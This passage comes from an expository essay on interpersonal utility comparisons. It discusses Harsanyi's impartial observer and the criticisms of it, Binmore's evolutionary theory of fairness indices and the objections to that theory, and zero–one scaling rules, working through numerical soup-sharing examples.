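To choose the soup impartially, Seth imagines an even chance of being either child. Chowder is worth ½ × 6 + ½ × 1 = 3.5, and tomato soup is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 5 = 2.5, so he opens the chowder. We now have a single rate, within the range of 1/2 to 2 that the children's own judgements allowed.

Seth's lotteries also show how he compares utility levels. He judges Eve with chowder to be slightly better off than Adam with tomato soup. A second observer, Ruth, obeys the same rules but has different extended preferences.

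| | Seth | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Being Adam with chowder | 6 | 9 |
| Being Adam with tomato soup | 0 | 3 |
| Being Eve with chowder | 1 | 0 |
| Being Eve with tomato soup | 5 | 12 |
| Chowder, with an even chance of being either | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Tomato soup, with an even chance of being either | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Adam's utils that one of Eve's is worth | 4/3 | 4 |

Like Seth, Ruth respects both children's preferences, but she opens the tomato soup. Harsanyi's conditions allow her rate of 4, even though it contradicts what the children agreed about who minds more.

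Mongin shows that this gap is in Harsanyi's own formal statement. To derive one utilitarian formula for everybody, we must also assume that all observers have the same extended preferences. Without that assumption, each observer has a separate formula, a result Mongin calls the "Many Impartial Observers" theorem.

The equal chance is also questionable. Harsanyi argues that an impartial observer would not know who they were going to be, and so should treat every possibility as equally likely. Mongin finds neither step compelling and thinks the second is especially weak. Probabilities can represent an observer's degrees of belief, and these need not be equal just because the observer is ignorant. If Seth thought he was twice as likely to be Eve as Adam, chowder would be worth about 2.7 to him and tomato soup about 3.3, so he would open the tomato soup.

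His rate of exchange would still be 4/3, because we found it from lotteries with stated odds. But the weight he gives Eve's utils when he chooses for both children would double to 8/3. If we saw only which soups he opened, we could not separate how likely he thought he was to be Eve from how much he thought soup mattered to her. Mongin uses the lotteries with stated odds to separate them. One could instead defend the equal chance as a way of treating people equally, but Mongin objects that the argument would then assume much of what it was meant to prove.

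### Shared causes and shared preferences

Harsanyi did not think that well-informed observers would differ as Seth and Ruth do. His reason is that people's tastes have causes, such as their genes, education and experience. If R_A stands for everything about Adam's psychology that explains his tastes, the utility he gets from a situation x is

u_A(x) = V(x, R_A),

and Eve's is V(x, R_E). The function V represents the laws of psychology. It is the same for everyone, since all the differences between people are in R. Anyone with Adam's causal history would have his preferences, so an observer who knew the laws could work out what being Adam is like, and any other observer would get the same answer.

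Harsanyi admits that we know very little about V, so we have to rely on our own estimates, which are most likely to be wrong for people whose backgrounds are very different from ours. He also allows that we may be unable to make some comparisons, for example when people claim to greatly enjoy a kind of abstract art that we don't enjoy at all. But an estimate can be mistaken without being meaningless, and on his view Seth and Ruth disagree only because one or both of them are wrong about the psychology.

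Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that this confuses what people's preferences are about with what makes them have those preferences. He imagines someone whose taste for comfort, c, over excitement, e, grows with age, t. We can represent these preferences in either of two ways:

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e,

V = log c + (100/t − 1) log e.

V is U divided by t/100, so at any given age the two functions rank all combinations of comfort and excitement in the same order. For a life with log c = 2 and log e = 1, U rises from 1.25 to 1.5 between the ages of 25 and 50, while V falls from 5 to 3. Neither the rise in U nor the fall in V shows whether the person likes getting older, because age is a cause of these preferences and the formulas contain no information about how much anyone wants to be a particular age.

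In the same way, Harsanyi's function gives Adam's ranking of soups when we put in R_A and Eve's when we put in R_E. It does not rank being Adam against being Eve. We could include Seth's and Ruth's causal histories to explain why their extended preferences differ, but Seth and Ruth would still disagree.

Broome's own example is a choice of careers. He prefers being an academic, with an academic's character and pay, to being a financial adviser, with an adviser's character and pay, because he values adding to knowledge. He expects an adviser to have the opposite preference. He knows he would care less about knowledge if he were an adviser, but he compares the two lives by the values he has now.

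Mongin makes a similar point with a banker and a shoemaker, adapted from a fable by La Fontaine. The banker would rather be poor and light-hearted, and the shoemaker would rather be rich and worried, though both may understand perfectly what each life is like. Mongin adds that predicting how well a situation would satisfy Eve's preferences is different from preferring to be Eve. Observers who all knew the laws of psychology might agree on every prediction and still want to be different people.

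Mongin thinks Harsanyi's argument really supports comparing amounts of utility directly, without using the observers' preferences. If V(x, R_A) is an amount of satisfaction, everyone who knows the laws will calculate the same amount. But V then already contains the comparison, so the observer no longer supplies it. And laws about choice alone cannot determine V, because multiplying it by 10 for everyone with Adam's psychology would not change any of the choices it predicts.

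Broome finds another argument for agreement mixed in with the one about causes. If Seth took on all of Eve's characteristics, nothing of Seth would be left. Being Eve would therefore be as good for Seth as for Ruth, and if each prefers whatever would be better, they must prefer the same lives. Broome accepts that being Eve would be equally good for both. But he doubts that rational, well-informed people always agree about which life is better, because lives contain different kinds of goods, and no objective scale fully ranks amounts of one kind against amounts of another. An academic and a financial adviser can weigh knowledge and luxury differently without either making a mistake.

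These objections don't rule out comparisons between people. Broome is sure that such comparisons are possible, but concludes that they must rest on something other than preferences. Binmore also rejects Harsanyi's reason for expecting agreement, but he looks to social evolution for a better one.

### Do gambles measure welfare?

If every observer had the same extended preferences, they would agree on an exchange rate between different people's utils, as measured by gambles. But Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, objected that such utils need not measure welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) report that Sen considered both of Harsanyi's theorems hardly relevant to utilitarianism for similar reasons. Mongin (1994) quotes a passage in which Sen says that a true axiomatisation of utilitarianism would have to allow us to formulate individual utilities independently.

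To illustrate the objection, suppose that Adam's and Eve's welfare can be measured on a common scale, and that both are so cautious that their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the square root of their welfare.

| Outcome | Welfare (Adam, Eve) | Total welfare | Utility from gambles (Adam, Eve) | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100, 0 | 100 | 10, 0 | 10 |
| Y | 36, 36 | 72 | 6, 6 | 12 |

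An observer who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions and gives each person's utils equal weight chooses Y, while someone who adds up welfare, as the classical utilitarians wanted, chooses X. The observer is in effect giving more weight to a gain in welfare when it goes to somebody worse off. Sen and Weymark object that Harsanyi never gave a reason to think that utility and welfare rise in proportion.

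Harsanyi replied that Sen was objecting only to the word "welfare". He argued that if society ought to maximise a weighted sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, then those utilities represent people's interests for the only purpose that matters. He wrote that acting on the sum while refusing to call its terms welfare was a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen held that we have a separate idea of how large a gain in welfare is, which we know by introspection and need not derive from gambles.

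Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether that separate idea is definite enough. She compares it to asking whether a cubic package that is twice as big as another needs a doorway twice as wide. We know which package is bigger, but "twice as big" could refer to the length of its sides, the area of its faces or its volume, so the question has no answer until somebody chooses one. Greaves thinks that before decision theory, it was similarly indefinite how much better off one person was than another. If so, Harsanyi was free to make the idea precise using gambles, and no fact made Adam's welfare in the table above 100 rather than 10.

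This is a good reply if we know only which outcomes are better for Adam. It is weaker if we have another measure of welfare, such as Edgeworth's count of just-perceivable increments of pleasure, because we would then need a reason to measure welfare by gambles instead. Ng (1999) gives one, arguing that utility from gambles is the same as the subjective utility that people can compare, apart from the zero point.

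Greaves's defence concerns how to measure gains within one person's life. She sets aside the rate for comparing gains between two people, so even if she is right, Seth and Ruth have no reason to settle on the same rate.

People's attitudes to risk can also distort the rate. Suppose Seth thinks that Adam and Eve are equally well off when both are poor, when both are comfortable and when both are rich. Adam would give up comfort for a gamble between being rich and being poor if his chance of being rich were at least 50 per cent, but Eve would need at least 75 per cent. If Seth assigns 0 to being poor and 100 to being rich, whether as Adam or as Eve, the principle of acceptance requires him to assign 50 to being comfortable as Adam and 75 to being comfortable as Eve. He therefore has to abandon one of his three judgements.

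Harsanyi could say that Eve's caution is evidence of how much comfort matters to her. That may be true, or she may just dislike taking chances. In the second case, Seth's original judgements were reasonable and the method has forced him to change them.

### Sympathy in place of empathy

Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, keeps extended preferences but changes how observers form them. Harsanyi's observers use empathy to imagine being each person. Adler objects that an observer could not have some features of another life without being somebody else. For example, an observer born in 1980 could not have been born in the first century BC or the sixteenth century AD, but may have to compare lives from those two centuries.

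Mongin describes a related worry, that if Seth completely took over Eve's mind, Seth would no longer be the one comparing. He thinks Harsanyi can avoid this, since the observer works out what it would be like to have the causes of Eve's tastes and does not have to become her. But this doesn't help if the relevant causes include something that Seth could not possibly share, such as her date of birth.

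Adler therefore replaces empathy with sympathy, meaning concern for another person. (Binmore instead uses "sympathy" for concern that enters one's own payoff.) Seth asks which outcome he would prefer if he cared fully about the person in it, not whether he would rather be Adam with chowder or Eve with tomato soup. He can take Eve's tastes into account without treating them as decisive.

Adler also drops the assumption that all observers agree, and bases comparisons on many sympathetic observers whose preferences may differ. One cautious way to combine their preferences would be to accept only what they all agree on. If Seth and Ruth formed the preferences in the earlier table out of sympathy, we could conclude that Adam with chowder is better off than Eve with chowder, but not that either soup is better for the two children together. This approach would therefore again produce a range of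 rates.

Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, doubts that the change helps. If sympathetic observers must follow Eve's preferences about her own life, they will rank her outcomes just as empathetic ones do. If they may overrule her, Adler needs a theory of when they should. Gandjour also warns that leaving out facts such as a person's date of birth can bias the comparison, because how bad a disability seems may depend on the medicine and other resources available at the time.

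Gandjour's main criticism is that the newer models, like Harsanyi's, do not compare how strongly different people prefer things. Mauro Rossi's model, for example, develops Davidson's idea that we interpret other people by assuming they resemble us. Rossi supposes that we expect others to form the same preferences as we would in the same circumstances. But Adam and Eve are usually in different circumstances, and Gandjour argues that we can then compare only the ratios between each person's own preferences. We might find that Adam cares three times as much about his soup as about where he sits, and Eve only twice as much, without learning which of them cares more about soup.

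Gandjour argues against Adler by repeating Weymark's objection that utilities derived from gambles rank outcomes correctly but don't measure how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another. Harsanyi proposed conversion ratios to put everyone's utilities into a common unit, but Gandjour replies that nobody can deduce these ratios from the individuals' utility functions.

He goes too far when he says that such models allow only ordinal comparisons (rankings without amounts). Seth's choices among lotteries give an exact rate of 4/3, whether he forms his preferences by empathy or by sympathy. But that rate measures how Seth trades one child's interests against the other's. To treat it as a measure of how strongly the children feel, we would need some reason to trust his rate over Ruth's. The children's own choices among gambles don't provide one, because they are consistent with both rates.

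## How does Binmore say that people come to compare utilities?

Both of Harsanyi's arguments require a rate of exchange between Adam's utils and Eve's, and Binmore complains that Harsanyi never explains where the rate would come from. The observer in the aggregation theorem has one, but the observer is imaginary, so nobody can find out what it is. In the other argument, people choose from behind a veil of ignorance, as though they had forgotten who they are. Harsanyi's veil is so thick that they also forget how their society compares people, so they have to construct a standard from nothing. He expects everybody to construct the same one because he thinks rational people in identical situations think identical thoughts. Binmore doubts this, and even if it were true, we would know only that people behind the veil would agree on a rate, not whether it was Seth's 4/3, Ruth's 4 or something else.

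Binmore instead asks how people make comparisons in ordinary life. He thinks we already use something like Harsanyi's imagined choice, which Rawls called the original position, to settle small matters such as how to share a dish when there isn't enough for everyone. We do this without thinking, using rates of comparison that evolved in our culture. If so, we could discover these rates by observation, without deducing what a perfectly rational person would think.

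### Sympathy and empathy

Binmore's theory depends on distinguishing two kinds of preference. Someone with *sympathetic* preferences cares about another person's welfare, as Adam does when his mixed payoff is u_A + a · u_E and a is positive.

*Empathetic* preferences are the extended preferences of Harsanyi's impartial observer, who compares being one person in one situation with being another person in a different situation. Ślepowroński repeats Binmore's Garden of Eden example, in which Eve is modest, while Adam likes apples and doesn't mind being naked. Someone who knows this may prefer being Eve wearing a fig leaf to being Adam eating an apple. Even someone who is shameless and hates fruit has to make this comparison using Eve's feelings about nakedness and Adam's about apples.

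Only sympathetic preferences enter a game's payoffs. Seth may be sure that he would rather be Eve with a fig leaf than Adam with an apple, and still do nothing to find her one. On Binmore's account, he uses his empathetic preferences only to work out what would be fair. The weight that a player's payoff gives to someone else's is therefore separate from the rate at which the player's empathetic preferences compare people's utils. Seth could put no weight on Eve's payoff while judging that one of her utils is worth 4/3 of one of Adam's.

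### From insurance to strangers

Binmore thinks selfish people need a sense of fairness because they meet repeatedly. If Adam and Eve play the Prisoner's Dilemma over and over, with no known end, each can punish the other for playing hawk by playing hawk in return. The worst Eve can do to Adam in the long run is hold him to an average payoff of 1. So if he cares enough about the future, he will keep to any pattern of play that gives him more than 1 on average, provided she punishes him for departing from it. The *folk theorem* generalises this to other repeated games.

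Always playing dove gives each of them 2. If Adam instead plays hawk on every third occasion while Eve plays dove, he averages about 2.33 and she about 1.33. Both numbers are above 1, so this is also an equilibrium, as is a similar pattern in Eve's favour. Repetition makes cooperation possible, but the players can cooperate in many ways and their interests conflict over which to use. A leader could choose for them. Binmore thinks that our foraging ancestors had no leaders and that fairness evolved as their way of choosing.

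Binmore begins his history with food sharing. A vampire bat that goes about sixty hours without feeding is likely to die. Bats that have found blood share it with hungry roostmates, including unrelated ones who have helped them before, and so in effect insure one another. Binmore imagines two human ancestors who forage separately and share what they find. Neither knows beforehand who will be lucky, so each has to consider what the arrangement would give them if they were lucky and if they were unlucky. This requires each to weigh two of their own possible futures against each other.

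Kinship already gives people who live among relatives a reason to weight one another's gains. By Hamilton's rule, evolution should make Adam count a full cousin's fitness as one-eighth of his own. Families then took in outsiders by marriage or adoption and treated them as honorary relatives. Binmore guesses that this was at first a kind of mistake, in which people applied habits from family life to a different game. Such mistakes usually die out, but they can last if the behaviour they lead to is also an equilibrium among strangers.

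In the last step, people combine the two skills. Someone who can imagine being an unlucky future self, and who is used to weighting a cousin's gains, can imagine being a different person and weight that person's gains too. Because kinship can't set the weight for a stranger, Binmore thinks people learn it as they learn most social behaviour, by unconsciously copying those they admire or who seem to be doing well.

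Kinship explains why people give weight to each other's utils better than it explains why they would agree on a rate of exchange. If Adam and Eve are cousins, Adam counts one of Eve's utils (measured in offspring) as 1/8 of one of his own. Eve counts one of Adam's utils as 1/8 of one of hers, so she treats one of hers as worth eight of his. Their rates for converting her utils into his are therefore 1/8 and 8. Agreement on a common standard has to come almost entirely from the last step, imitation, for which Binmore has the least direct evidence.

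### What a social index does

Binmore represents a society's standard by giving each person a positive number called a *social index*. Let x_A be Adam's index and x_E be Eve's. Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, sets out two fairness norms that use them. The utilitarian norm selects the outcome with the largest value of

u_A/x_A + u_E/x_E.

The egalitarian norm selects the best outcome at which

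(u_A − s_A)/x_A = (u_E − s_E)/x_E,

where s_A and s_E are the players' payoffs if they carry on as they are. Only the ratio of the indices matters. Seth's rate of 4/3, for example, corresponds to indices of 4 for Adam and 3 for Eve, or 8 and 6.

An index is the number of a person's utils that make up one common unit. If Eve's index is large, each of her utils counts for little. A utilitarian then favors Adam, whose utils count for more. An egalitarian gives Eve more utils, because she needs more to match his gain. Raising a player's index therefore hurts that player under the utilitarian norm but helps them under the egalitarian one. The table shows this for the Meeting Game, with Adam's index fixed at 1.

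| Eve's index | Utilitarian location | Eve's payoff there | Egalitarian location | Eve's payoff there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3 | 34 | 8 (nearest) | 18 |
| 1 | 8 | 18 | 6 | 26 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 4 | 32 |

Ślepowroński states the opposite, that a large index is an advantage under the utilitarian norm and a small one is an advantage under the egalitarian norm. He does so because he multiplies payoffs by the index, whereas Binmore divides by it. An index of 2 in one convention is an index of 1/2 in the other, and both describe the same society. To interpret a high index, readers need to know which convention the writer is using.

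The egalitarian formula matches what social psychologists call equity theory, which holds that people think a division is fair if each person's gain is proportional to their worth. The idea goes back to Aristotle, and Binmore cites laboratory studies in support of it. Those studies don't settle what determines a person's worth in a given setting, which might be need, effort, merit or rank. Binmore's theory is meant to explain this.

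### Where the indices settle

Harsanyi wanted everybody behind the veil to have the same empathetic preferences, but Binmore lets Adam and Eve bring different ones and bargain over the difference. Either of them may then get a better deal by misrepresenting these preferences and acting as though a different rate were correct. Binmore calls a set of empathetic preferences an *empathy equilibrium* if no player could better satisfy their personal preferences by pretending to have different empathetic preferences.

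A society can reach this point without anyone deliberately lying. If people who happen to hold a self-serving view of what is fair do well, others will copy them, and the view will spread until it no longer benefits those who hold it.

The Meeting Game gives a rough idea of the pressures but does not replace Binmore's proof. Suppose custom assigns both players an index of 1, so that location 6 is the fair meeting place. Adam begins to act as though the right indices were 3 for him and 2 for Eve, which would make location 7 fair. In Zeuthen's comparison of risks, Eve gave way between 6 and 7. If she does so here, men in Adam's position will learn to see 3 to 2 as fair. Adam gave way between 7 and 8, so the custom stops at 7.

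That is Nash's solution, and Binmore argues that social evolution will generally bring the egalitarian outcome into line with it, provided that circumstances stay the same. If n_A and n_E are the payoffs at Nash's solution, the indices should settle where

x_E/x_A = (n_E − s_E)/(n_A − s_A).

In the Meeting Game this is 20/30, so one of Eve's utils counts as one and a half of Adam's. Shapley's test gives the same weight.

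Fairness is useful even if it ends up selecting what rational bargainers would have agreed on anyway. One reason is that people can go straight to the fair outcome without negotiating. Another is that circumstances change faster than customs. Suppose two new meeting places open. The first would give Adam 40 and Eve 26, and the second would give them 34 each. Adam would gain 36 and Eve 24 at the first place, and they would gain 30 and 32 at the second. The old indices of 3 and 2 make the first place fair, because each player's gain divided by the index is 12. Nash's solution is the second place, since 30 × 32 is more than 36 × 24. Until the indices adjust, Adam and Eve will agree on the first place, although hard bargaining would have led them to the second. Both will still do better than they did at location 7.

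### Keeping a promise made behind the veil

Binmore says that whether a society's norm is utilitarian or egalitarian depends on whether anyone can enforce the deal. Suppose both indices are 1, and two people bargain without knowing who will be Adam and who will be Eve. Location 8 gives Adam a gain of 36 and Eve a gain of 16, an average of 26. Location 6 gives each of them 24. Since each person has an equal chance of being Adam or Eve, both prefer location 8, which is the utilitarian choice.

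Then they find out who they are. The one who turns out to be Eve gains 16, while going back behind the veil for a fresh draw would give her 26 on average. Unless an outside authority holds her to the agreement, she can reject the result and ask to start again, like the loser of a coin toss who insists on another toss. People who foresee this will look for the best agreement that nobody will want to reopen. They choose location 6, because there a person's gain is the same whoever they turn out to be.

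Harsanyi and Rawls both assumed that people would keep to the imaginary deal, Harsanyi because of a moral commitment and Rawls because of a natural duty to comply with just institutions. Binmore thinks neither is entitled to this assumption. He also thinks that Harsanyi's utilitarian conclusion follows from it, and that Rawls avoided the same conclusion only by abandoning the standard theory of choice under risk. Without the assumption, the result is much closer to what Rawls wanted.

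By this reasoning, a fair constitution for a trade union or a company would be utilitarian, because the courts can enforce it. For a sovereign state it would be egalitarian, because judges, police officers and ministers have interests of their own and nobody outside the state can make them keep its promises.

Binmore finds some support in anthropology. Hunter-gatherer societies that survived into the twentieth century, from the Kalahari to Greenland, had no bosses and shared food, especially meat, fairly equally. Their members were not especially kind. In some of these societies, Eve could grab food from Adam if she thought he had more than his share, and he could not resist if the others agreed with her. This is at least the sort of enforcement his argument requires. But Ślepowroński points out that foraging societies vary a good deal, and that nearly all the modern ones live where farming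 is difficult, so they may be a poor guide to how our ancestors lived.

The argument also requires that the person with the worse deal be able to renegotiate it. Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, suggests that this requirement may explain why so many societies between the first farms and modern industry were very unequal. Many of them depended on slaves, who could not walk away.

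### Power

A theory can explain how people come to hold a standard without giving anyone a reason to accept that standard. Binmore openly calls his theory descriptive, and says that neither he nor anyone else has moral authority for their hopes for society.

Binmore therefore agrees with Robbins that people who compare satisfactions are following conventions, but he also tries to explain those conventions. He thinks all humans inherit the same basic machinery of fairness, just as they inherit a capacity for language, but the indices differ between societies as French differs from Japanese. If Seth and Ruth had grown up in the same village, they would probably have absorbed the same rate.

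But they would have agreed without either of them learning anything about how Eve feels. Evidence about Adam's real tastes could have overturned the judgement of the children who chose clam chowder for lunch. By contrast, an index survives because it helps people coordinate, and it could do so just as well if it greatly understated what one of them stood to lose.

On Binmore's account, power shapes the indices. Adam's other invitation for the evening moved Nash's solution to location 8, where he gains 10 and Eve gains 16. If he regularly has such an alternative, her index should eventually rise from two-thirds of his to 1.6 times his. A utilitarian planner who used these indices would then favour Adam because of his stronger position, as would one who used Shapley's weights.

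The same example may help to explain Binmore's odd prediction that people of high status will get a smaller share of whatever is being divided fairly. With the invitation, Adam takes 10 of the 26 utils that he and Eve gain by meeting, compared with 30 of 50 before, though his total payoff rises from 34 to 40. A strong position can therefore bring a smaller share of the gain and a better result overall. Binmore may have this in mind, but it does not fit well with his own example of the poor relative at an eighteenth-century dinner who did not dare to take a large helping.

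If the indices come from power, an outcome can't be justified as fair because it fits them, since they have adjusted to fit the outcome. If a society's slaves had an index of 1 and its masters an index of 100, the egalitarian norm would treat a gain of 1 for a slave as equal to a gain of 100 for a master, and everyone who had absorbed the local standard might sincerely call the result fair. Ślepowroński cites a similar objection by Mozaffar Qizilbash. Rawls designed the original position to keep people's existing advantages from influencing the result, but Binmore's version lets those advantages influence it through the comparisons.

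Binmore answers that reformers have to work with the standards people actually hold, because nobody will consent on grounds of fairness to a reform that seems unfair to them. He doubts that preaching against slavery would have achieved much when even Aristotle thought some people were natural slaves. This is practical advice about when a reform can succeed, but it doesn't help a reformer decide whether raising the slaves' index would be an improvement. That is the kind of question most people want answered when they ask how to weigh Adam's gains against Eve's.

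### Sugden's crossroads

Some critics doubt that this description is right. In his reply to Binmore's lecture, the economist Robert Sugden calls him "too Kantian to be a true disciple of Hume" and takes up one of his examples, which car should give way in heavy traffic. In Sugden's experience, the driver who reaches the junction first goes first, and when there are queues on both roads the drivers take turns. Drivers follow this rule because they expect others to, and they resent people who break it because those people leave them worse off. Nobody has to imagine an original position or compare utilities. Sugden thinks the rule probably spread because it is easy to learn and works in many places.

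Binmore agrees that customs usually develop gradually, in ways that are hard to model. But he holds that fairness norms are a special kind of custom and that Rawls and Harsanyi discovered something real about how they work. He also says that his theory doesn't require anyone to do the calculations. A Nash equilibrium can describe either what perfectly rational players would do or where a process of trial and error settles. So evolution may produce the outcome of a bargain that never took place. He admits that moving between the two interpretations like this is speculative.

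That answers the charge that his theory demands too much thinking, but it doesn't show that evolution would arrive at this equilibrium when a simple rule such as "first come, first served" would also prevent collisions. The best evidence for Binmore would be cases where people break the simple rule because of who is involved. He mentions a woman loaded with shopping who meets a teenage boy in a narrow corridor. If the boy steps aside even when he got there first, people are taking account of what each stands to lose. Sugden could still say that the boy is just following another learned rule, to give way to people with heavy bags.

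Some psychologists now think that people can reason about hypothetical agreements. Le Pargneux (2025), in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, reviews work on "virtual bargaining", in which people ask themselves what they would agree to if they could negotiate. He finds that such reasoning can contribute to moral judgements. This makes Binmore's account of fairness more plausible than Sugden's example suggests, but people could bargain in their heads without using anything like a social index.

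### Watching the neighbours

Binmore's foragers cooperate because others will notice and punish them if they don't. Seabright argues that this puts Binmore in a dilemma. If foragers could watch one another closely enough to prevent cheating, they could also have bargained over how to share, and people with a gene for fairness would have been at a disadvantage against harder bargainers. If they couldn't, a sense of fairness might have been useful, but selfish people would have cheated whenever they were alone and cooperation would have collapsed.

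In *Why do people cooperate?* (2006), Binmore replies that fairness evolved before language. Our ancestors could see what their neighbours were doing long before they could negotiate with them, so they needed some other way to settle on a division. This deals well with the first half of the dilemma. Seabright had suggested that a group need only meet occasionally to agree on its rules, but our ancestors couldn't have done this before they could talk.

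The second half is harder to answer. Seabright describes hunters who split up in the forest, where someone who found honey could eat some and hide the rest. Binmore replies that watching people takes almost no effort in a small community, and recalls that his neighbours in a village enjoyed it. But a village street is easier to watch than a forest, and Binmore himself says that foragers secretly hoard food when they think they can get away with it.

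Seabright's solution is that people evolved to care about more than themselves and their kin. They return kindness and punish cheating even when doing so does not benefit them, a disposition known as *strong reciprocity*. He thinks a few such people would be enough, since selfish people would then have a reason to behave well in order to be trusted. Gintis (2006) also defends strong reciprocity in *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice*, and denies that moral rules are solutions to Nash's bargaining problem. He also objects that the equilibria in the folk theorem are not dynamically stable when a game has several players, so a society that was disturbed might not return to them.

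Binmore replies that Gintis's standard of stability is too strict, because no fixed strategy in an indefinitely repeated game could meet it. He and Larry Samuelson have argued that a population would instead drift for long periods among equilibria that leave each person's payoff unchanged. If so, people's payoffs can be stable even as their strategies change. Ross (2006), in *Evolutionary game theory and the normative theory of institutional design*, sides with Binmore against both critics.

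Much of this argument is about what belongs in the payoffs. If Gintis and Seabright are right, concern for others changes people's own payoffs, as in the models of altruism and reciprocity, and part of what Binmore assigns to social indices would belong in those payoffs instead. Binmore grants that most people will make small sacrifices for strangers, which he traces to a time when everybody in the group was related. He denies that the concern is large, and points to experiments modelled on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Slightly more than half of subjects cooperate the first time they play it, but in experiments where people can contribute to a common fund, about 90 per cent contribute nothing once they have had practice. He thinks beginners cooperate because they are applying a norm from everyday life, where they would meet the same people again.

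In the ultimatum game, responders go on rejecting low offers even after practice. This is compatible with both Binmore's theory and his critics', although it may look like better evidence for the critics. Binmore points out that every possible division of the money is a Nash equilibrium of the game, so players who arrive with a fairness norm are already at an equilibrium and have little to learn. He also reports that in a two-stage version of the game, no weights on the two players' money could explain what his subjects did. This counts against the simplest models of altruism, including Fehr and Schmidt's, but less against reciprocity, which depends on how people have treated each other as well as on what they receive.

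Binmore concedes that if Gintis and Seabright prove right, he would have to rewrite substantial parts of his book *Natural Justice*, though he believes its main message would survive.

Kalai's theory of bargaining left open what the ratio of the players' gains should be. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* offers a rival to Binmore's account of this ratio, proposing that it comes from competition for partners. When individuals can choose whom to cooperate with, how much each must receive depends on the other partners they could find. This would explain unequal but proportionate shares without an original position. As in Binmore's theory, though, somebody with better alternatives can get better terms, whether or not the gains mean more to that person.

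### From the dinner table to the state

Binmore hopes that people will eventually use the original position to reform whole societies. Ślepowroński objects that this goes against Binmore's own warnings. Binmore often criticises others for generalising from small, close-knit groups, and he explains cooperation in the laboratory as a habit that people bring into a setting it does not suit. Taxation in a country of millions may be another such setting. A taste for equal sharing that protected foragers from hunger might make a modern economy less productive, and Binmore's theory provides no way to decide how much production to give up for fairness.

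Binmore had partly anticipated this. He insists that the original position will work on a large scale only if we use it as we already do on a small one, with the indices people actually have, and he recommends it for problems that are too big for direct negotiation. But he also says the indices vary with the setting, even within a culture. Two neighbours may have settled on one rate for sharing food and another for taking turns to speak, and a government couldn't use either rate to work out how to divide the cost of a hospital between them.

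Ślepowroński also objects that Binmore hardly considers the alternatives to fairness norms. Large societies also coordinate through hierarchy and markets. A baker and a customer can trade at the posted price without either judging whose utils are worth more. Binmore accepts that self-interested bargaining often replaces fairness in commerce. But people won't entrust some decisions to prices or rank, such as which patient a public hospital should treat first. A fairness norm could settle these decisions if everyone involved had absorbed the same indices. However, imitation gives people a common standard only if they have been copying one another, and many citizens of a large country never have.

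## Can a rule or a common yardstick fix the scales?

People who have never copied one another's customs could still compare utilities if everyone accepted the same rule for setting the scales. The simplest is the *zero–one rule*, which gives each person's worst outcome the number 0 and their best the number 1. If u is any von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function for Adam, his new scale is

û(x) = [u(x) − u(worst)] / [u(best) − u(worst)].

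Rescaling u does not change û, because an added constant cancels in both differences and a multiplier cancels in the ratio. The rule therefore removes the arbitrary zero and unit. As with WIN and LOSE, it makes the scales comparable only if as much is at stake for one person as for the other.

### Liver for lunch

The rule also requires a list of outcomes from which to take the best and the worst. Suppose the children in Jeffrey's example can have clam chowder, tomato soup or no lunch. Their parents score each option on the zero–one scale and pick the one with the highest total. Then they find liver in the fridge. Nobody would choose it, since Adam loathes it and Eve would just as soon have no lunch.

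| Option | Utils (Adam, Eve) | Scores without liver | Total | Scores with liver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chowder | 6, 0 | 1, 0.5 | 1.5 | 1, 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Tomato soup | 0, 3 | 0.4, 1 | 1.4 | 0.8, 1 | 1.8 |
| No lunch | −4, −3 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.67, 0 | 0.67 |
| Liver | −24, −3 | – | – | 0, 0 | 0 |

The parents were going to serve chowder, but now they serve tomato soup. The liver widens Adam's range from 10 utils to 30, so each of his utils counts a third as much as before. One of Eve's utils was worth 1⅔ of his and is now worth 5, far above the 1/2 to 2 that the children's own judgements allowed.

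The parents could avoid such surprises by scaling over every conceivable lunch, whether or not it is in the house. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) shows that if we scale over only the available options, removing one can change how we rank the rest. If we scale over all possible options instead, the ranking of the available ones can depend on how people feel about options they can't have, which Arrow ruled out.

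They think Arrow was too strict, and borrow an example from the economist David Pearce. Five kindergarten children face two options. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies a terrible death. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If each child's utility is scaled from 0 to 1 over these two options, x wins by 4 to 1, because the extra toy takes each of the four from 0 to 1. If the scales also cover the possible outcomes in which one of the other children dies instead, a single toy makes almost no difference to the healthy children's scores, and y wins by nearly 5 to 4.

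Adding an outcome to the list can change the exchange rate only if it is a new best or worst outcome for one of the children. A sandwich worth 2 utils to Adam and 1 to Eve would not change either child's scale, because the list already has something better and something worse for each of them. But possible outcomes have no natural limit, so a planner could change the ranking just by thinking of an outcome worse than any on the list for one of the people involved.

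Gonczarowski and Segev (2024), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, scale each person's utility over the Pareto-optimal outcomes only. This excludes liver and no lunch, and the two soups tie at 1 each. Adding an option that nobody wants then can't change the ranking, but adding one that gives one child a feast and the other a bare crust still can.

### Hausman's dilemma

In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (1995) argues that a popular view of well-being leaves no alternative to the zero–one rule. On this view, people are well off to the extent that the world is as they prefer it, whatever they feel about it. Comparing Adam with Eve then means comparing how high each stands in their own preference ranking.

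If we know only the order in which people rank outcomes, we can compare very little between them. We could count the outcomes that each person ranks below the present one, but the count depends on how finely we divide outcomes, and it becomes infinite once we include lotteries. It also depends on which outcomes each person happens to have imagined, which hardly seems morally important. Hausman concludes that we can compare only three positions in people's rankings: the top, the bottom and somewhere in between.

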